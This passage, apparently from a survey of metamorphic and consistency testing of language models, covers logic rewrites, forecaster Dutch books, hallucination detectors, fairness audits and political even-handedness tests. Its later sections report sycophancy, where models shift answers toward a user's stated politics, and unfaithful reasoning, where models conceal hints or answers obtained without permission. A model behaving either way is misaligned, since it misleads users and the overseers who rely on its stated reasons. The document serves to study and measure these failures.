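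One relation in the large trial leaves the input unchanged, which provides a baseline. The model violated it in 10% of groups. These violations can't come from a bad rewrite, so they must reflect variation in the model's answers, including harmless changes of wording that the comparator mistook for disagreement. Inserting extra words gave a violation rate of 17% on the same four tasks and almost the same number of groups, so more than half of that rate could have occurred without the extra words. Changing capital letters gave a rate no higher than the baseline, but this comparison is rough because those tests included a larger share of questions and inferences.

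To study random variation in another way, the researchers reran each of the 99,099 groups that had failed nine more times. Counting the first run, 28% of the initial violations appeared in all ten runs and 62% in at least six, while 8% never recurred. The researchers conclude that the violations are not artefacts of randomness.

This conclusion is well supported for the violations that recurred every time. If there are two possible labels and the rewrite has no effect, the answers disagree in at most half of runs on average, so the chance that a violation recurs in all nine reruns is at most 1 in 512. The evidence is weaker for violations that appeared five or six times out of ten, because a model that gives each label about equally often for both inputs would produce the same pattern. The researchers also did not rerun the groups that had passed, some of which would have failed on another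 run.

Recurrence was a poor way to separate real faults from false alarms. In the hand-checked sample, 21% of real violations recurred in all ten runs, compared with 23% of false alarms. Among false alarms caused by a bad rewrite, the share was 46%, because a garbled question, such as one about the "apitpul" of Chile, is just as confusing on every run. A tester who kept only the violations that recurred in all ten runs would discard about four-fifths of the real ones, and about 60% of those kept would be real, almost the same share as before filtering.

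### Rewriting with logic

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LGMT*, tried to avoid bad rewrites by using first-order logic, a formal notation for statements with words such as "all", "some", "and" and "not". Each test item has premises and a conclusion, written in both English and logic, and the model has to classify the conclusion as true, false or unknown. *LGMT* rewrites the logical version with a rule that preserves its meaning, and a language model translates the result into English. For example, "All birds can fly" becomes "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird".

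Zhou and colleagues contrast this with changing "car" to "vehicle" in the premise "My car has four wheels". The original premise supports the conclusion "I own a car", but the new one doesn't, so a model should change its answer.

They tested six models on 3,091 pairs of inputs, using 20 types of relation. The models are newer than those in the earlier trial, though no longer the latest. Between 20.8% and 29.4% of pairs violated a relation. Averaged over the models, the rate was lowest, at 16.3%, when the tool reorganised the premises, for instance by changing their order. It was 24.8% when the tool rewrote formulas and 33.1% when it replaced the original terms with abstract symbols or new names. In one case, after the tool replaced the terms with letters, a model no longer accepted a valid conclusion about text-summarising software.

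The violation rate was highest, at 33.8%, for changes to the conclusion, but some of these violations are disputable. One rule adds a false alternative to the conclusion, such as "or five times five equals one", which should make no difference to someone who knows arithmetic. But if the premises contradict the original conclusion, a model that relies only on the premises might reasonably answer "unknown" to the longer one, because no premise concerns multiplication.

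To measure false alarms, Zhou and colleagues sampled 360 of the 4,613 violations. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, checked whether each English translation matched its logical formula and flagged 54 as doubtful. People then examined those 54 and found that four differed in meaning from their formulas. Another false alarm came from misreading a model's output, so the false-alarm rate was 5 out of 360, or about 1.4%.

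This rate is far below the 38% in the earlier trial, plausibly because formal rules and three fixed labels prevent many errors. But people did not examine the other 306 translations. If GPT-5.4 had missed a changed meaning in one out of twenty of them, the rate would be between 5% and 6%. The method also works only on text that has a logical version, which excludes most of what people ask language models.

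The items' labels also make it possible to calculate what share of wrong source answers the relations flagged. GPT-5.2 gave a wrong source answer for 26.7% of pairs. For 16.4% of pairs, it gave the same wrong answer to both inputs, so there was no violation. The relations flagged the remaining 10.3%, which is 38% of all wrong source answers.

| Model | Source answers correct | Pairs with a violation | Same wrong answer twice | Wrong source answers flagged |
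|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 16.4% | 38% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 73.5% | 20.8% | 18.2% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.4% | 25.4% | 22.2% | 36% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 69.9% | 24.7% | 19.6% | 35% |
| o4-mini | 69.4% | 22.1% | 21.7% | 29% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 72.4% | 29.4% | 13.9% | 50% |

Even with much more precise rewrites, the relations missed at least half of the wrong source answers for every model. More precise rewrites reduce false alarms, but they can't reveal an error that the model repeats on the rewritten input.

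Zhou and colleagues set the temperature to zero to remove random variation, except for o4-mini and DeepSeek Reasoner, which did not support that setting. The violation rates for those two models may therefore include more disagreement by chance. Since answers can vary even at zero temperature, it would have been useful to measure how often each of the six models disagreed with itself on repeated runs of the same input.

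A lower violation rate does not always mean a better model. The results in the table come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Without that request, DeepSeek Reasoner had a lower violation rate (20.7% instead of 29.4%) but was less accurate, with 61.8% of source answers correct. It gave the same wrong answer to both inputs in 29.4% of pairs, about twice as often as with the request.

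Developers commonly use metamorphic tests to monitor changes in a model's behaviour. Terragni recommends starting with five to ten relations, running them whenever the model or prompt changes, and tracking the violation rate. A sudden rise is a good reason to investigate, even if many violations are false alarms. But the rate could fall because the new model repeats its mistakes more consistently, and different phrasing in its answers could change the number of comparison errors. Checking a small labelled sample at the same time would help distinguish these cases.

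### Models as part of the test

In the large trial, ordinary code made the changes for 15 relations, and Hermes 2 rewrote the inputs for the other 21. Hermes 2 was also one of the three models tested, which makes its results partly circular. For example, a model that always interprets "biweekly" as "twice a week" may write "twice a week" when it paraphrases a sentence about a biweekly meeting that takes place every two weeks. It will then give the same wrong answer to both versions, and the relation will hold.

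The researchers acknowledge this possible bias. Hermes 2 had the highest violation rate of the three models, so it gained no obvious advantage, but its rate might have been higher still with another model's rewrites. They did not formally validate the rewrites, although preliminary checks seemed satisfactory. By default, LLMORPH also uses the model under test to rewrite inputs, which makes the test circular.

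It is fairly common to use language models both as the system under test and as a tool for testing. Of the 93 studies that Zheng and colleagues reviewed, 70 tested language models and 34 used them to help with metamorphic testing, so 11 did both. Some of the 70 use metamorphic relations to detect invented facts, and others test dialogue, code or agents. Using a different model for the rewriting reduces the risk of circularity, though two models can make the same mistake.

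The results also depend on the comparator. Terragni writes that its similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". The researchers examined preliminary results by hand and chose score thresholds that kept 75% of the real violations in those results and missed the rest.

The same similarity model also compared free-text answers with the labels. If the label was "son" and the language model answered "successor" to the source input and "son" to the follow-up input, the similarity model would mark the source answer wrong and also report a violation. Both oracles would then be counted as reporting a fault, although both answers were right. Some of the agreement between the relations and the labels may therefore come from the similarity model making the same mistake in both comparisons. This is most likely in naming relationships, where both oracles reported a fault in 30% of groups.

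A tester can avoid the similarity model by asking the language model for one of a few fixed labels, as Zhou and colleagues did, or for code whose results a program can compare. For longer answers, a person can compare a sample of the pairs and estimate how often the similarity model is wrong. Judging whether two answers agree is usually easier than judging whether either is correct, so this check takes less expertise than labelling the answers.

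## Consistency checks when nobody knows the answer

The datasets in the previous section had labels, so researchers could count the errors that the relations missed. Nobody can label the result of an election that hasn't happened yet, and no human player can reliably correct the best chess programs. A tester can still look for contradictions between a model's answers. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it should give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage, because a team has to get through the group stage to win.

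Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) use this example in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to introduce a way of testing models that may exceed human ability. The method is a form of metamorphic testing in which the examiner must understand the rule but doesn't need to be good at the task.

### Chess programs

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays better than any person, rates each position from −1 (a loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a win). Fluri and colleagues checked these ratings against four rules. When a player has only one legal move, the rating should be the same before and after it. The rating should also barely change after the program's own recommended move, because the earlier rating is already based on best play. Swapping the positions of White and Black should not change the rating, nor should rotating or reflecting the board if it has no pawns and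 neither side can castle.

The table gives the share of positions in which two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

| Check | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
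| Colours swapped | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The first row is not quite comparable with the others, because it uses the largest difference among several versions of each board. Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, which allowed White to checkmate, Leela's estimate for Black fell to 0%.

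Letting Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the positions that produced the largest contradictions. In one comparison, it found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling, although it found fewer small differences. A low failure rate on random positions is therefore weak evidence of how a program would do against someone looking for its mistakes.

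### Forecasts and court cases

Fluri and colleagues next asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 about future events. They scored each contradiction from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong.

| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The probabilities of an event and its negation add up to 1 | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrased questions get the same probability | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Totals never fall over time, and record times never rise | 42.0% | 16.0% |
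| P(A given B) × P(B) = P(B given A) × P(A) | 68.6% | 58.8% |

The last rule is a form of Bayes' rule, and both sides equal the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 improved least on it, which the researchers took as a sign that complicated checks may keep revealing faults in better models. But the high rates in that row partly reflect a stricter threshold. The score for this rule is the square root of the difference between the two sides, so a difference of 0.04 counts as a strong violation, while the negation rule requires a difference of 0.2.

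The researchers asked exactly the same question four times and concluded that random variation accounted for less than 20% of the strong violations.

In their third experiment, one model used the facts of 500 cases from the European Court of Human Rights to predict whether the court would find a violation in each. Paraphrasing a randomly chosen fact rarely changed the prediction. Paraphrasing the fact the model weighted most heavily reversed half of the "no violation" predictions, but only 7% of the "violation" predictions.

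The researchers also asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide on bail for 1,560 defendants, and then altered each defendant's criminal record. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. The rule that an extra crime should not help a defendant comes from law rather than logic, but few judges would dispute it. Fluri and colleagues suggest that the model did fairly well because it could apply a simple rule to the few simple facts in each case, but a consistent rule can still be legally wrong.

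These language models are now several generations old, so their failure rates do not apply to current ones.

### From a contradiction to a score

A model contradicts itself if it gives a probability of 0.7 to an event and 0.5 to its negation. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) measures such contradictions by how much money a trader could win from them. Each probability serves as the price at which the model will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if the prediction comes true. Here the trader sells the model both tickets for $0.70 + $0.50 = $1.20. Exactly one ticket will pay, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents whatever happens. If the two prices added up to less than $1, the trader would buy both tickets instead. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss for one side a Dutch book.

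If prices were fixed, the trader could repeat this trade and win an unlimited amount, so Paleka and colleagues let the prices move as the trader bets. A trader who moves a ticket's price from *a* to *b* earns ln(b/a) if the ticket pays and ln((1 − b)/(1 − a)) if it doesn't. The trader does best by choosing two new prices that add up to 1 and give the same profit whether or not the event happens. In the example, these prices are about 0.604 for the event and 0.396 for its negation.

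- If the event happens, the profit is ln(0.604/0.7) + ln(0.604/0.5) = −0.147 + 0.190 = 0.043.
- If it doesn't, the profit is ln(0.396/0.3) + ln(0.396/0.5) = 0.277 − 0.234 = 0.043.

This guaranteed profit is the model's score for the pair. For probabilities p and q, it is

V(p, q) = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)),

which is 0 when p and q add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues count a score of 0.01 or more as a failure, which is roughly what a model gets for answering 0.5 and 0.6. Errors near 0 or 1 cost more. Probabilities of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but they score 0.057, more than five times as much. This seems right for most purposes, since the difference between a 1% and an 11% risk usually matters more than the difference between 50% and 60%.

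The same calculation works for ten rules, so a tester can average the results. One rule requires P(A) × P(B given A) to equal P(A and B). OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed more than half of the negation checks.

### Whether consistent forecasters are more accurate

Testers could instead ask about past events, whose outcomes they know, but *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2026) warns that knowledge of the outcome can leak into such tests in many ways. A consistency check avoids this problem and gives a result immediately, but it is a useful substitute only if consistent forecasters also tend to be accurate.

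To find out, Paleka and colleagues used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. All the questions concerned events after the forecasters' training data ended. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25. The table shows how strongly inconsistency correlated with the Brier score. A value near 1 means the more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

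| Check | Forecasting websites | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

On the news questions, the forecasters that did better on negation tended to be less accurate. The combined figures are also weaker evidence than they appear, because stronger models tend to be better at everything. For example, the error rate on a general knowledge exam correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. The researchers also tested few forecasters and excluded those with a Brier score worse than 0.25.

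A forecaster can easily pass some checks without knowing anything. One that always answers 0.5 satisfies the negation rule and six of the other nine rules. It fails the rule in the first row of the table, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. This may help explain why that rule was a better guide to accuracy than negation.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026) tested 15 newer models in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They gave each model a stock's last 60 daily returns, divided the possible returns for the next day into four ranges, and asked in separate sessions for the probabilities of the 14 events that these ranges can form. They then calculated the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked at fixed prices. One model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring ranges but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who buys a ticket on each range and sells one on the combination,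 staking a third of a dollar on each ticket, makes about 1.1 cents.

The average profit per dollar ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The ranking by consistency closely matched the ranking by Brier score, with a correlation of 0.91. But the Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models may have seen the outcomes in training. The correlation also compares whole models on one kind of question, so it can help someone choose a forecaster but not decide which of that forecaster's answers to trust.

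Most of the contradictions were not random. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer on all five runs 95% of the time, yet its answers to related questions still contradicted each other. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way", made the contradictions worse. Asking about all 14 events at once nearly eliminated the contradictions. This may be why *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which compared probabilities for several outcomes of the same event, found excellent consistency in most models.

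### Detecting invented facts

Several tools use consistency to detect hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. SelfCheckGPT samples several answers to the same question and treats disagreement as a sign that the model made something up. Semantic entropy, a related measure, first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "1874" and "in the year 1874" count as the same. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the entropy is

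H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

If a model dates a lighthouse to 1874 in seven answers out of ten and to 1847 in the other three, the entropy H of its answers is 0.61 nats. If all ten answers give 1874, H is 0, whether or not the date is right.

*Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which ChatGPT gave a false answer to a question about a section of US food and drug law. ChatGPT repeated the answer when asked again, so SelfCheckGPT gave it a hallucination score of only 0.1. The paper's tool, MetaQA, rewrites the answer into statements that mean the same and statements that mean the opposite, then asks the model whether each is true. The model contradicted itself, and MetaQA gave the answer a score of 1.0. DrHall, another tool based on metamorphic testing, has the model do the same task in a different way and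 checks whether the answer changes.

Yang and colleagues compared MetaQA with SelfCheckGPT on four models using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged answers that are false with the share of false answers that the tool flags. MetaQA's scores were higher by 0.154 to 0.368. On Mistral 7B, a small open model, MetaQA scored 0.435 and SelfCheckGPT scored 0.205. That is a large improvement, but 0.435 is still modest, since a tool that flagged every answer would score about the same if 28% of the answers were false.

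All of these tools rely on false answers being less stable than true ones. Suppose 70 of a model's 100 answers are true, and that 90% of the true answers but only 40% of the false ones pass a consistency check. Then 63 true and 12 false answers pass, and a passing answer has an 84% chance of being true. Now suppose the false answers are common misconceptions that the model learned in training, and 90% of them pass as well. Then 63 of the 90 passing answers are true, which is 70%, the same share as before the check.

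There is evidence that models can be consistently wrong. Paleka and colleagues cite an experiment by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between accuracy and consistency across paraphrases on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit popular falsehoods. In the *LGMT* experiment on logic, described earlier, at least half of each model's wrong answers persisted after the rewriting. MetaQA is also partly circular, because the model under test both writes and judges the altered statements. A model that has firmly learned a falsehood can label every restatement of it true and every denial false.

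### Prompting and training for consistency

If inconsistency is a sign of error, making a model more consistent might also make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues tried a simple method, telling GPT-4 to write the opposite of each question and answer both together. Strong violations of the negation rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. The rate for Bayes' rule also rose, from 58.8% to 68.6%, although with only 51 sets of questions this could be chance.

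Paleka and colleagues replaced a model's forecasts with the trader's adjusted prices. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rule the researchers had used to adjust them, but they were not reliably more consistent on other rules or reliably more accurate.

Some arithmetic shows why the gain is small. If the forecasts are 0.7 for an event and 0.5 for its negation, the closest consistent pair is 0.6 and 0.4. Adjusting to that pair lowers the total squared error by 0.02 either way, from 0.34 to 0.32 if the event happens and from 0.74 to 0.72 if it doesn't. But if the event happens, the error of the first forecast, which is probably the one the user asked for, rises from 0.09 to 0.16. The adjustment moves both forecasts equally because their inconsistency doesn't show which was more accurate.

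Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried to supply that information in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. For each question, a model wrote related ones, such as its opposite, and GPT-5.1 searched the web and made a forecast for each. A smaller model then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revised the forecasts. The researchers had trained it to be accurate on questions with known outcomes, to be consistent, and to stay close to the original forecasts. They compared this method with other ways of revising the forecasts.

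| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of totals that should equal 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −42% |
| Closest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The two methods that removed every contradiction were less accurate than the two that left some. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in Brier score shrank from 9.3% to 2.7%, so most of its advantage depended on the evidence behind the forecasts. Because its training also used real outcomes, the experiment doesn't show what training for consistency alone would achieve.

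In *Revealed Rationality* (2026), Andrews proposes using the trader's largest guaranteed profit as a training penalty, which would not require knowing any outcomes. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model could learn to do well on such a measure without forecasting any better.

### What a contradiction proves

Like any violation of a valid metamorphic relation, a contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong but doesn't show which. When the answers are probabilities, it also sets a minimum size for the error. Andrews and Sarkar show that the guaranteed profit per dollar staked equals the distance to the nearest consistent set of forecasts, measured by the largest change to any one forecast. For forecasts of 0.7 and 0.5, the profit is 20 cents on two one-dollar stakes, or 0.1 per dollar, so at least one of them must be wrong by 0.1 or more, whatever the true probability is.

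When forecasts don't contradict each other, the minimum error that a consistency check can establish is zero. Asking more related questions can raise this minimum but never sets a maximum. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. This forecaster's answers can all be consistent, however many questions a tester asks.

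## Paired prompts for fairness, sycophancy and stated reasons

Later events show whether a forecast was correct, but much of what people ask language models for can't be checked this way. No later event will show how warm a job reference should have been, or how strongly a chatbot should have argued for a tax cut. A tester can still write two versions of a request and state how the replies should compare. For example, a reference for Maria should be as warm as one for Mario if their records are the same.

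Researchers call such tests audits, counterfactual tests or paired prompts. They often don't use the word "metamorphic", but the structure is the same.

| Test | Source input | Follow-up input | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic swap | A loan application from a man | The same application from a woman | Same assessment |
| Sycophancy | A question | The same question, after the user states an opinion | Same answer |
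| Political even-handedness | A request to defend one party's health policy | A request to defend the other party's | Equally helpful replies |
| Hint | A multiple-choice question | The same question with a hint at one option | If the answer moves to that option, the reasoning mentions the hint |

### Changing whom the request is about

CheckList's invariance tests replaced one name with another. *GenFair* (2025) extended the idea to combinations of details such as religion, occupation and income. Srinivasan and Abdel generated 37,000 source inputs from 15 templates and ran the first 7,000 on GPT-4 and Llama 3. Their eight relations remove, replace or reorder the details, and all require the reply's tone to stay the same. A small classifier labels the tone as an emotion, such as happy, sad or angry, and any violation counts as a fairness fault.

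By this measure, GPT-4 had a fault in 73% of pairs and Llama 3 in 69%. The rates were 54% and 51% with one older way of generating the sentences, and 39% and 36% with another. Srinivasan and Abdel treat the higher rates as a sign of a better test, but a relation that every pair violates would score 100% even if all the violations were false alarms. They report no human check of the violations, so the share of false alarms is unknown.

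It may be large, because some of the relations are doubtful. In one example, the source input describes a young male nurse who is recognized for his care of patients, and the follow-up input describes a young female nurse who receives no recognition. The relation requires the same tone in both replies, although a sympathetic reply to an unrecognized nurse would sound different whatever the nurse's sex. Faults were also especially common when the tool changed age or economic status, yet career advice for someone out of work probably should sound different from advice for someone on a high income. Reordering the details produced comparatively few violations. The researchers could have used that violation rate as a rough baseline for chance variation, but they did not subtract it.

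*Poli-Bias* (2026) used a better-controlled swap. It gave models legally equivalent scenarios about international conflicts and changed only the countries. Two Qwen3.5 models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, rejected the scenario's premise for one country but not the other in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs. The other models did so in at most 2.8%. The two Qwen models scored about the same as the others on control pairs, which suggests that the change of country caused the gap. A model might still have a defensible reason to reject only one premise if the scenario contradicts well-known facts about only one of the countries.

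A violation also doesn't show what caused it. *Polistemics* (2026) tested how well models convey information about political parties, a task that voters already give them. When the models had good information, scores for the German parties ranged from 94% to 99%. The gaps between parties grew when the information was poor. With one Qwen model and no relevant information, the left-wing party Die Linke scored 28 points below the other parties. Most of the gaps came from how well the models expressed uncertainty and kept to their sources. Impartiality contributed little, so training a model to be more neutral would probably do little to reduce the gaps.

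### Stating who is asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to align its answers with the views that a user states or implies, as *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) puts it. To test for it, the tester asks a question q, then asks it again after a sentence u such as "I've always thought rent control was a mistake". The relation is

f(u + q) = f(q).

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, used a version in which u states the asker's identity. They gave six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, survey questions that the Pew Research Center had already asked Americans. For each question, they checked whether the model's answers were closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers. The table covers the 500 questions on which the two parties' supporters differed most, and each range shows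 the lowest and highest values across the models.

| How the asker is introduced | Questions on which answers were closer to Democrats' |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view…" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view…" | 14–43% |

Earlier audits asked such questions without an introduction and concluded that models lean left. Törnberg and Schimmel reproduced that result, but the third row shows that it does not hold when the same models answer a self-declared conservative.

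Some of the shift may be a false alarm. A model could misread "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as an instruction to answer as a conservative Republican, and then its answer should change. Wording such as "I'm a conservative Republican. What do you think?" would be harder to misread.

The shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left, measured by the distance between the models' answers and the survey results. Models that already sided with Democrats on three-quarters of the questions had less room to move left. The models that leaned furthest left without an introduction also moved furthest right, with a correlation of 0.80, and Törnberg and Schimmel argue that a model with fixed convictions would do the opposite. The correlation is suggestive, but it rests on six models. Both the initial lean and the size of the shift are also calculated from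 the starting position, so random error in measuring it would create some correlation on its own.

### Mirrored political requests

In an even-handedness test, the two prompts ask for different things. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposing sides. For example, one prompt asks for help with a Democratic position on healthcare and the other with a Republican position. The replies should show similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score.

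| Model | Even-handed pairs | Replies that acknowledge opposing views | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Near 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. Anthropic ran both without a system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation), but gave its own models one that told them to be even-handed. It acknowledges that system prompts can make an appreciable difference.

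The separate refusal score is necessary because a model that declined every request would treat both sides alike. Anthropic's even-handedness score also requires both replies to be helpful, so it combines a relation between the outputs with a property of each one.

Requiring equally strong evidence for both sides can cause false alarms. Suppose one party claims that crime rose last year, the other claims that it fell, and official statistics show a fall. An honest model cannot find equally good evidence for both claims. The relation is less likely to cause false alarms for requests that depend on values, such as whether a lower crime rate is worth the cost of more police.

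Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the replies, and used GPT-5 as a second grader on a sample. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two disagreed most about Llama 4's replies. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs as even-handed when one reply was polite and neutral but avoided the request, for instance by saying only that the issue is complex. Claude rejected these pairs. Both graders had the same written instructions, so the disagreement was over how to interpret the relation.

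Newer models score higher. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes that model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. According to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article on the machine-run news site The Stochastic Parrot, Anthropic reported 99% for its three newest models in October 2026, but the site could not find how many pairs were used or what graded them. The site ran its own 36 pairs on two of these models, and a judge from another company accepted between 34 and 36 of them. Even 36 out of 36 would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 8%, so the test is too small to confirm a figure of 99%.

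High scores on single replies may not carry over to long conversations. The company Vetto had a model play the user in 54 political scenarios of 26 to 30 messages, and four models graded the results against 11 rubrics. Grok 4.3 passed 72% of the time, Claude Opus 4.8 57%, GPT-5.5 34% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 30%. These rates are lower than Anthropic's partly because Vetto tested whether a model stays neutral under pressure, while Anthropic tested whether it helps both sides equally.

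### Hints and stated reasons

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers would like to use this text to learn why a model answered as it did. There is no list of a model's real reasons to compare it with, but a tester can plant one. The tester asks a multiple-choice question x, then asks it again as x′ with a hint that points to option h. If R(x′) is the reasoning that the model writes for the second version, the relation is

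f(x) ≠ h and f(x′) = h ⇒ R(x′) mentions the hint.

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In some prompts, the user suggested an answer, and in others, the correct option in every worked example was (A). When these cues pointed to wrong answers, the accuracy of GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the cue.

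In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Benton and colleagues repeated the test on models trained to reason at length. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer the model appeared to have obtained without permission. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, and newer models may have different rates.

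A model can also switch to the hinted option by chance, in which case the hint had no influence for it to report. The researchers corrected for this by measuring how often models switched between options that the hint did not favour. Suppose a question has four options, and the model switches to the hinted option in 30% of cases and to one of the two remaining options in 10%. Chance then accounts for about 5% per option, or a sixth of the switches to the hinted one. A model that always reported the hint's influence would mention the hint in only five-sixths of those switches, so an observed mention rate of 25% is corrected to 0.25 ÷ (5/6), or 30%.

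An omission may not always be a fault. If a user writes "I think it's B", a short explanation could reasonably leave out the user's own remark. But if a model finds the answer key in a file it should not have opened, an explanation that presents the answer as the model's own work misleads anyone who relies on it to supervise the model. The same metamorphic relation applies to both cases, but the second omission matters far more.

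### Which differences are faults

Suppose a patient tells a medical chatbot, "I've had a new headache for two weeks, and my jaw hurts when I chew." If the patient is 25, a strained jaw joint is a likely explanation, and an ordinary appointment will probably do. For a 75-year-old, the same symptoms suggest giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that almost never occurs before age 50 and can cause blindness within days. The chatbot should tell the older patient to see a doctor the same day.

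A relation that required the same advice for both ages would raise a false alarm against a chatbot that got this right. Worse, it would pass one that ignored age and told both patients to wait. The correct relation is directional:

urgency(age 75) > urgency(age 25).

Suppose the patients are both 75 and speak the same words to a voice assistant, one with a Glasgow accent and the other with a Lagos accent. Both need to see a doctor the same day, so the right relation is invariance: the advice should not change with the accent. Accent can still carry some medical information. If the complaint were a fever, for example, a Lagos accent would make recent travel to a region with malaria slightly more likely. A good doctor would ask both patients about travel instead of guessing from their voices, but the decision to do so depends on views about how to treat people as well as on probabilities.

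In other cases, only part of a reply should change. Suppose a patient and a pharmacist both ask whether it is safe to take ibuprofen with warfarin, a drug that slows clotting. The pharmacist can use an explanation of how ibuprofen affects platelets and the stomach lining. The patient mainly needs to know that the combination can cause serious bleeding, and what to take instead. The tester should let the vocabulary and detail vary but require both replies to give the same warning. A general similarity measure would either reject these replies for their different wording or accept a pair in which only the pharmacist received the warning.

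Adding "I'm a pharmacist" to a prompt is the same transformation as adding "I'm a conservative Republican", because each adds a sentence about who is asking. The form of the test therefore doesn't distinguish a model that helpfully changes its explanation for a pharmacist from one that sycophantically changes its political opinion for a Republican.

A general fairness relation makes the tester's choices explicit. If x and x′ differ only in an attribute from a set P, it requires

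d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ ε.

The tester has to choose P (the attributes that should not matter), d (the measure of difference) and ε (the largest difference to allow). Srinivasan and Abdel put age and income in P, used tone for d and set ε to zero. A tester who compared the advice instead of the tone, or left age out of P, could reach a different verdict on the same replies.

These relations rest on value judgements, whereas the relations for the sine program follow from geometry. The tester can do without the correct reply but still has to know which differences between replies are acceptable, and has no oracle for that either. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that fewer models will count as even-handed if a test compares more aspects of their replies.

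### Who might decide

Britain's Equality Act 2010 gives a tester a starting point for P by listing nine protected characteristics, including age, race and sex. It also allows a service to treat people of different ages differently if this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, as it plainly is for the patient with the headache. But the tester still has to decide what is proportionate in less obvious cases. Accent is not on the list, although treating someone worse because of an accent can amount to racial discrimination. The Act also doesn't specify how similar two letters of advice must be.

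Developers' published rules are more specific. Anthropic wants Claude to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions, to make the best case for most viewpoints on request, and to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. The rules don't specify which viewpoints fall outside "most" or who decides whether a consensus exists. They also apply only to Anthropic's own platforms. Businesses that build on Claude may configure it to reflect their own views, so the same pair of replies could be a fault in one product and intended behaviour in another.

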